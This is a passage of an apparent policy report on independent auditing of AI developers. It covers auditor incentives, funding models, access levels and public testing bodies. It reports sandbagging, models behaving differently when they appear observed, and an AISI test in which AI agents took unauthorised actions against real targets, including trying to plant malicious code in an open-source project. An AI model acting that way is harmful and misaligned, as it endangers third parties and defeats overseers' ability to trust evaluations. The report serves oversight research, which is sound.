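Near the end of the second year, the team also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of plants, while the back-checks found such readings at 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

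The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired it, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

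About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' pollution. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of readings). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

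The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, cut their pollution, while cleaner plants had little reason to respond. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants at less than 1.5 times the limit.

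The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that pay mattered. The study also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might in time have begun to collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

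### What carries over to AI

Auditors in Gujarat changed their reports when their incentives changed, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would behave differently. Formal safeguards can also fail. Gujarat limited auditors' years of service and threatened to disqualify those who cheated, but this did little while plants could still shop around for an auditor and nobody repeated the readings.

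The back-checks are harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same method should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Some claims about AI systems can be checked in the same way. A second team can rerun a fixed set of prompts and count the failures, or confirm that a company keeps its logs for as long as it promised. But there is no agreed unit for how manipulative a chatbot is, and no agreed limit on how much help with a weapon is too much. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often leave the threshold for a pass unstated. If two teams reach different answers, one may have been lenient, or both may be honest, so paying auditors to agree with the back-checker would reward conformity.

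A developer can change its system several times in ten days, so it would have to preserve the audited version for the second team to test. Gujarat's rules listed the pollutants that every auditor had to measure, but an AI auditor and its client may agree to leave out a risk, and a back-check of the auditor's results would not cover it.

A sensible adaptation would use random back-checks for the parts of an audit that a second team can repeat exactly. For the rest, a second team could review the same evidence and publish its disagreements, which would not affect anyone's pay. Even accurate reports may change little unless someone penalises bad results. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant's electricity to be cut off, but the White House agreement is voluntary.

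### Other ways to choose and pay

AI evaluators now get most of their funding from philanthropy and developers. In an appendix on the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is so little evidence about how they perform. They want progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026.

| Who pays | Who would usually choose | Effect on the motive for leniency | Main weakness |
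|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee | Auditee | Strongest | Strict auditors may lose work |
| Industry levy | The body that runs the fund | Weak, if developers have no say in selection | Large contributors may influence that body |
| Government | Public body | Weak, if reappointment depends on quality | Needs a budget and staff who can judge auditors |
| Insurer | Insurer | Weak for losses it covers | Little interest in harms it does not cover |
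| Customers | Customers, alone or together | Weak for faults that affect them | Each may wait for others to pay |
| Philanthropy | Donor or evaluator | No fee to lose, but access still matters | Money may stop; donors have their own priorities |

Levies need not be large. If a developer with $10 billion in revenue paid 0.1% of it, the fund would receive $10 million, enough for five audits at the $2 million each used earlier. Deciding who controls the fund is harder, because an industry body with a board of developers could favour lenient auditors for all of them.

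Brundage and colleagues single out insurers and regulators as payers who care more about accuracy than about satisfying a client. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, but only on losses the policy covers. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects people who never find out and never sue, the insurer loses nothing. An insurer may also respond to an alarming finding by excluding that risk from the policy.

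Customers also tend to overlook harms to other people, but evidence from finance suggests that auditors can be less lenient when customers pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

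An evaluator funded by philanthropy does not depend on the developer's fees but can run short of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls current funding brittle and warns that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess.

The Gujarat results are the best available argument for not letting companies choose their own auditors, but they do not show which alternative is best. Researchers ran the fund and chose the auditors at random, and a government department or industry body might be less impartial. Random selection from a qualified list would limit that risk, whether the money comes from a levy or public funding. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, which would suit audits of AI developers.

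### A small pool of experts

Even an auditor chosen by lot may have friends at the company, own its shares or hope to work there. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in evaluating the most advanced systems have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and many experts in the field own shares in the developers.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. A wait before joining an auditor keeps people from judging their own recent work, and a wait before joining a developer gives auditors less reason to please a company they hope to work for. But long waits would exclude some of the few people who understand the newest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who holds no shares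 in the company. Recent employees can find it difficult to sell their own shares at short notice, since many AI companies are private.

Finance also has rules of thumb for how much an audit firm should depend on one client, typically a warning level of 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that served all six companies in the White House agreement for equal fees, and had no other income, would get about 17% of its fees from each, which exceeds both levels. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold, at least until auditors have more clients.

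Disclosure of conflicts of interest is easier to arrange. The AEF-1 standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, requires members to disclose these conflicts and bars payment that depends on results. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, has also published reports on unreleased models independently of their developers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, includes conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should disclose. Disclosure lets readers discount a report from a dependent auditor, but the auditor still has the same reasons to be lenient.

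### Grading independence

Readers could use such disclosures more easily if auditors stated their independence on a common scale. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3. Operators who review themselves score 0, a separate team in the same organisation scores 1, and an outside firm that the auditee hires and pays scores 2. To score 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, and have enforceable rights of access.

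They also grade, in the same way, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit and whether the auditee could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An audit by a regulator's appointee gets 0 if the appointee relies on the auditee's own model to check logs that the system wrote about itself, because the model may share the system's blind spots and the logs may be false.

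Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what better grades would achieve, using inputs they chose themselves: a hired outside firm reports 90% of the faults it finds, and a regulator's appointee reports 100%. The Gujarat averages imply a much wider gap. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were over the limit and auditors reported about 16% as over. If all their errors favoured the plants, they disclosed around 35% of violations, compared with about 86% under the new system. AI auditors may well be more honest than the old Gujarat auditors, but nobody has yet repeated enough of their work to know.

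## What an outside auditor is allowed to see

Even an honest auditor can miss a serious fault if the company shows it too little. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone break into computer networks. An auditor with access only to the public product can disprove the claim with one successful request, but can't prove it, because no one can try every request. When a request fails, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The auditor may also have no legal protection for testing the product.

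### What each kind of access can show

A research interface lets the auditor query several versions of the model, switch off the filters and read the chain of thought, the working a model writes before it answers. If the unfiltered model produces working attack code, the developer's claim that the system is safe depends on the filters, and the auditor knows to test those hardest. With access to the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the auditor can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and see the worst it might do. The auditor can also look for signs of sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

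Tests of the model show little about how the company behaves, so auditors also need access to its records and staff. The table draws on the types of access and the methods that Brundage and colleagues list.

| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | That a fault exists and users can trigger it | How common the fault is and which safeguard failed |
| Research interface | How the model behaves with and without its filters | Whether the public gets the same version |
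| Model internals | A better estimate of the worst the model could do | How people use it |
| Logs and test records | How often a fault occurs; whether the company ran the tests it described | Anything the company did not record or left out |
| Governance records | Who approved a release and after which checks | Whether the paperwork matches what happened |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What staff do not know or will not discuss |

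Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would put interviews first. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

A correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor may approve a developer's best-known chatbot while a version built for one customer has weaker safeguards. A model that is safe in conversation may become dangerous when it can use tools and work alone for hours. And if the company guards its public interface well but stores the weights carelessly, someone could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

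### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are the group's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Research interface to several versions; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the system |
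| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial inside access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Internals of all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
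| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, tests of chips and short-notice inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown way to break established cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. Its conclusions cover one system for a short time. For example, it might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

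At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. The auditor can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results but would probably miss a model the company had hidden.

An AAL-3 auditor also tracks the company's computing power to find hidden models. If the company's chips could have done 100 units of work and its records account for only 85, the chips may have been idle for the rest, or the company may have used them to train a model it did not disclose. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that countries may need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

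Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, although in one passage they call AAL-3 only "very difficult". AAL-3 requires records that the company cannot forge, and computing power is hard to track reliably. It also requires someone other than the audited company to pay. AAL-4 needs chips that can prove what they have run, and several audit teams with full access to the company. With large investments, Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

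In January 2026 they judged that the best current practice reached AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year. METR's work inside Anthropic that autumn resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal data. But METR was mainly studying how much AI had sped up the company's research, so its assessment was not an AAL-2 audit of a deployed system.

### How an audit goes out of date

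A developer can change a system's behaviour without changing the model, by rewriting the standing instructions, loosening a filter, adding a tool or sending some requests to a cheaper model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the one that made it sycophantic, so an annual audit could have been out of date after the first update. People may also start using an unchanged system for something the auditor never tested.

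Brundage and colleagues want every finding to carry validity conditions, which state what the finding depends on. For example, an auditor might certify that a medical chatbot rarely suggests a dangerous dose, as long as the developer keeps the same model and filter and does not add web search. Adding web search would suspend or downgrade the certificate until an auditor reviews the change.

New releases and serious incidents would trigger a review of this kind. The auditor would run automated checks continuously on behaviour that can change overnight. Governance and safety culture change more slowly, so a thorough examination once or twice a year may be enough.

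Such checks catch large changes much more easily than small ones. Suppose the medical chatbot answers 1% of test questions badly, and the auditor's program asks 2,000 questions a day. On a normal day about 20 answers will be bad, give or take four or five. If an update doubles the rate, the auditor will see about 40 and notice within a day. If the rate rises to 1.1%, the daily count will be about 22, which is within normal variation, and the auditor will need roughly six weeks of results to be confident that something changed.

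There is also no agreement on how large a change to a system should invalidate a finding. If every small adjustment did, auditors would never finish, but a loose rule would let a finding stand even after a series of small changes had added up to a different system.

The checks should also look like ordinary use. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. An auditor who tests from inside the company may therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing signals that it is being observed. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of real use do not help anyone anticipate new problems.

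### Why companies limit access

Details of a company's training methods and computing power would help its competitors, and an auditor with several clients could carry ideas from one to another. Each extra person with access also gives thieves another way to get this information. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

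Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive.

The third concern is users' privacy, which the law protects in many places. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders who cannot see conversations have poor alternatives. They can read developers' analyses, which often answer the questions that interest the developers, or study public datasets, which contain more casual use. Anthropic's pilot with outside research groups is one way around this problem.

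Other industries have long shared secrets with outsiders. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may read confidential files in a sealed-off room or computer system. Its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, under contracts that make them liable for leaks.

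The auditor also has secrets to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train the model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protecting both sides' information with PySyft, software that runs an evaluation on secure hardware, but only with small systems that were not in public use.

A company can still use any of these concerns as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count a refusal against the company if it has no good reason, as financial auditors do. They also recommend a fair process for settling disputes.

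### What laboratories now offer

AI laboratories have given outside auditors considerably more access since 2025, though mostly to METR. For a pilot review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received an unredacted internal critique of the report and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm, in a checklist, assumptions its assessment would depend on, since a limited audit requires some trust in the developer. For a later review, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version of a report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

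In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a pilot to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. OpenAI's embedded assessments with four organisations followed in November.

Laboratories have been slower to give up control over what evaluators publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control, out of concern for trade secrets. Under its older terms, Anthropic could veto a METR review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's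 internal report. In an earlier case, METR (2026) examined five redactions and judged that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

### Anthropic's new terms

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does because it cannot publish everything itself, since some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It expects evaluators to know how tests can go wrong, to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. But Stanciuc (2026)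 notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can redact any non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

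METR published the first results on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, with no payment from Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

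Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

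Still, the public learned something new from METR's access. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

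*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects politics and commerce to decide what the company redacts. Chiodo and Edwards also worry that evaluators who share an office with employees will befriend them and find it harder to criticise them.

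METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public and to disclose how much the company had removed, which partly answers these critics. But this is weak evidence that friendship doesn't bias auditors, because friendship could take much longer than eleven weeks to affect anyone's judgement. Anthropic also still decides what counts as confidential.

### When a shallow audit reassures too much

A shallow audit can do harm if people mistake it for a deep one. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI systems have a serious fault and that a shallow audit finds 30% of such faults. It catches six of the faulty systems and passes the other 14, so about 15% of the 94 systems with a clean report are faulty. A deep audit that finds 90% would catch 18 and pass two, so about 2.4% of the 82 systems with a clean report would be faulty. Anyone who mistakes the shallow audit for the deep one will underestimate the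 risk about sixfold.

Clean reports may lead people to use the systems more. Even if the developers repair all six faults, 14 remain, and once use rises by more than about 43%, those 14 will do more harm in total than the original 20 would have done. In that case, having no audit would have been safer. CDT warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

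Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit in some other fields, but argue that it is better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They want every report to state its level, its scope and anything the company refused to show. That would help careful readers, but a customer who sees only "independently audited" in an advertisement will not learn the level.

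Deeper access would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies seldom make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove or disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may score well only because training taught it to pass the tests. Cotra wants the evidence made public because safety standards cannot develop from judgements that others cannot examine, though much of that evidence is what companies most want to redact.

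## When a public body should evaluate systems itself

A public body does not depend on fees from developers, its staff can hold security clearances, and the law can give it access that a private auditor would have to negotiate for. But no government employs enough specialists to test every AI system in use, so governments have to choose which ones to evaluate themselves. Stein and colleagues propose a three-step logic for that choice, based on nine existing audit regimes.

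### From criticality to a suitable auditor

Who should audit a system depends on how critical the audit is. This in turn depends on how badly a failure could harm third parties, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify the company's claims, and how much damage leaked information could do. A public body, or a specialist it appoints, should carry out highly critical audits. Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardised.

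The next step is to consider efficiency, which depends on how many audits the industry needs, how rare the skills are, and who already has the staff and access or could get them quickly. Private firms can usually expand faster than a government office, so they are better suited to a large volume of routine audits. A public body can keep up with the work if the industry has only a few large companies.

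The last step is to pick the type of auditor that fits these conditions. Different types of auditor can develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. A public body might write a test that a private firm runs, or judge results that the company's own staff collected.

For the most advanced AI models, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require inside access, involve sensitive information and concern critical risks, such as those to national security. They would leave audits of a company's governance and security, along with standard benchmark tests, mostly to private auditors under public oversight.

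### The nine cases

Eight of the nine regimes are American, and the ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. Stein and colleagues looked for critical industries that innovate quickly and picked a typical product or security system in each. They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using public data as proxies for what they could not measure directly.

| Factor | Measure | Example |
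|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Likelihood and impact of a comparable accident in the UK's National Risk Register | Nuclear accident: catastrophic, so high |
| Uncertainty of the risk | Length of international technical standards and the share still being written | Aircraft: about 3,450 pages, 8% in progress, so medium |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the test is | Aircraft: trials in real conditions, so high |
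| Sensitivity of information | Strictest official limits on who may see it | Nuclear cybersecurity: restricted, so high |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index (the sum of firms' squared market shares) | Nuclear power: 1,500, so high |
| Rarity of skills | Salary for a comparable job | Nuclear cybersecurity analyst: $122,000, so medium |
| Public concern | Google News results about the industry's risks, 2019–2024 | Nuclear cybersecurity: 43 million, so high |

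Criticality consists of the factors in the top four rows. The next table averages those four ratings for each industry (low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 3) and shows which audit steps involve the public body.

| Regime | Criticality | Public body's part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.5 | Develops, collects and judges |
| Airworthiness of civil aircraft | 2.5 | Develops, collects and judges |
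| Medical software | 2.25 | Develops, collects and judges |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 2.0 | Develops only |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 1.75 | Develops, collects and judges |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.75 | Two of the three steps |
| Radio-frequency devices | 1.75 | Develops only |
| Companies' annual reports | 1.5 | Develops only |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 | Develops only |

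Public bodies are most involved in the three most critical industries and least involved in the two least critical. The pattern is weaker in the middle of the table. The failure of a national power grid would be catastrophic, yet the public body only sets the standards. Online platforms are rated less critical but get full public involvement, perhaps because a few companies dominate the market.

Some of the ratings are also questionable. Medical software and online platforms have the same likelihood and impact in the risk register, but Stein and colleagues rate the potential harm as high for medical software and low for online platforms. If they had rated it low for both, medical software would score 1.75, the same as radio devices. Long technical standards are a doubtful sign of uncertainty too, since engineers can write thousands of pages about a risk because they understand it well. Stein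 and colleagues concede that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

For advanced AI models, the average score across all seven factors ranges from 1.7 to 2.86. That range extends from below the score for defence contractors to above the score for nuclear plants, so it hardly narrows the choice. The reasoning behind the factors is more useful when applied to a particular test of a particular system.

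### A hiring tool and a biological risk

An employer's tool that ranks job applicants can seriously harm people it wrongly rejects, but a routine bias test is cheap and well understood. The tester compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 120 of 400 men and 90 of 400 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Two competent testers with the same records will get the same number. A leak of those records would expose personal data but would not help anyone build a weapon. Thousands of employers may need the test, and many statisticians can do it.

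Private auditors should therefore collect the evidence, but a public body should develop the test, because an auditor cannot settle whether 75% counts as a fault or whether selection rates are the right measure. Once the public body has set the measure and the threshold, the auditor can judge most results by calculating the measure and comparing it with the threshold.

The public body should assign the auditors for this test, or at least repeat a random sample of their work. Stein and colleagues would probably let the employer pick the auditor because the test is so standardised, but the Gujarat experiment is a strong reason not to. Pollution readings there were also standardised, and auditors chosen by the plants still misreported them.

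A public body should itself run white-box tests of widely used models for dangerous biological knowledge. A failure could kill people who have never used the model, and nobody knows how likely that is. A full record of the test would show others how to get the dangerous answers. The work is also labor-intensive. Stein and colleagues, with help from 11 experts, estimated that testing one model this way could take 10 to 100 full-time staff a month, compared with one to three people for a week to run standard benchmarks.

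But few companies build such models. If six developers each released four major versions a year, testing all 24 for biological risk would take between 20 and 200 full-time staff. A large country can afford to employ that many. Its own staff, or security-cleared specialists it appoints, should collect and judge the evidence, with the developer's engineers there to explain the model.

More people can help develop the test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the development needs no security clearance, because a test can measure how well a model helps someone troubleshoot ordinary laboratory methods. A government could pay outside groups to write questions about those methods and leave the classified parts to its own staff. If a harm may happen soon and nobody has a good test for it, Thurnherr and colleagues would have whoever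 can develop one fastest do so.

They also argue that testers of an open-weight model need to be able to retrain it, since anyone who wants to misuse it can do the same. Some closed models may also need this kind of testing, in case somebody steals or leaks the weights.

### What the study leaves out

Since Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the audits work, they had to assume that a regime is effective when the type of auditor suits the conditions. If an industry had settled on a bad auditing arrangement for political reasons, their reasoning could lead AI regulators to copy it.

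The study covers AI models and the companies that build them, so applying it to a hiring tool goes beyond its evidence. It has no separate category for civil society or academics, who often test systems without being appointed by anyone. It also doesn't cover what happens after the audit report, although a public body's power to act on a report may be the best reason to involve one.

Another weakness is that Stein and colleagues classify each regime by the institution formally responsible. Aviation ranks second among the nine regimes for public involvement, but a certificate issued by the regulator does not show who judged the evidence.

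### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Each time, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it relied on a single sensor that was giving false readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the aircraft in 2017.

The FAA had authorised a group of Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, and its schedule depended on their approvals. The company also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. Investigators for the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the arrangement involved conflicts of interest and that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate.

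In this report's terms, much of the certification was a first-party evaluation that a public body approved. The staffing estimates by Stein and colleagues slightly reflect this. Of roughly 1,820 FAA staff involved in audits, they estimate that about 226 oversaw manufacturers, individual delegates and organisations to which the FAA had handed some of its work.

Delegation only partly explains the crashes. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. A regulator that refused to delegate would need far more engineers or approve far fewer aircraft. But delegation is only safe if the regulator learns about important changes and can tell when the company is pressuring the employees who act on the regulator's behalf. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve those employees individually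 and barred companies from interfering with their work.

A government institute that lacks the staff or computing power to run a test on an AI system may accept the developer's results and comment on them, which would put it in the FAA's position without any formal delegation. The public might then hear that the government had tested the model. To prevent this, the institute could state in its report who designed each test, who ran it and who judged the results, and which of those people worked for the developer.

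### What the British and American institutes can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gets most of its influence from testing models before release, but it also studies models already in use. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks and found that recent open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models works well as a safeguard, though retraining may undo it.

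AISI can freely test open-weight models and examine their internals without anyone's permission. For the closed models that most people use, it needs the developer's cooperation to see more than the public does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Voluntary access therefore depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies, at least while most leading developers are American.

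Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access and do more to support private evaluators. AISI could help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify the firms that meet them. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for less critical audits, with a private market under public oversight. AISI would need a wider mandate from the government, and its technical staff would have less time for tests that only the state can do.

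Its American counterpart, CAISI, has fewer resources and less freedom. It tests models under voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size.

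Stein and colleagues estimated that a country with an AI industry as large as America's might need hundreds of public employees for audits if the risks stay high. If each cost $200,000 a year, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power.

CAISSI has also lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, would fill in as director. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. More recently, former officials told the Associated Press that staff were asked to report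 informally to a White House office.

ABC News reports that some people argue closer ties to the White House could bring CAISSI more money and influence. Those ties could also make it easier for politicians to soften a finding. Stein and colleagues consider public bodies likely to be independent because the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them, but list political interference as an exception. If a public body cannot publish its results, outsiders cannot tell whether politicians have interfered.

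Executive Order 14409 sets up a separate, voluntary process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The government asks developers of those models to give it access for up to 30 days before they share the models with selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the responsible agencies can catch their mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres independent of AI developers assess the tests, while officials with clearance keep the final decision.

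That proposal would keep secrets within a small group while separating the people who write the standard from those who check it. But the public would know little more than before. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the testing framework it completed in August.

### When a government test goes wrong

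Public evaluators can also create risks. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a test of how well AI agents could hack. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to see the worst they could do.

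Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. AISI said it knew of no harm to anyone.

The test's design was partly to blame. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI staff had also assumed they did not need to tell the models not to deceive people. A reviewer from outside the project could have asked beforehand whether the tasks were solvable, whether the agents needed the live internet, and how quickly somebody would notice if the agents attacked a real target.

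AISI found the problem itself, published a technical report, and in October published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It deserves credit for that openness, but it was still investigating its own mistake. A public body that runs dangerous tests needs someone else to inspect its safeguards, just as private auditors need someone to inspect their files. The need is greater if the body is not free to publish, because the people its agents attacked might never learn who was responsible.

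### When the state runs the system

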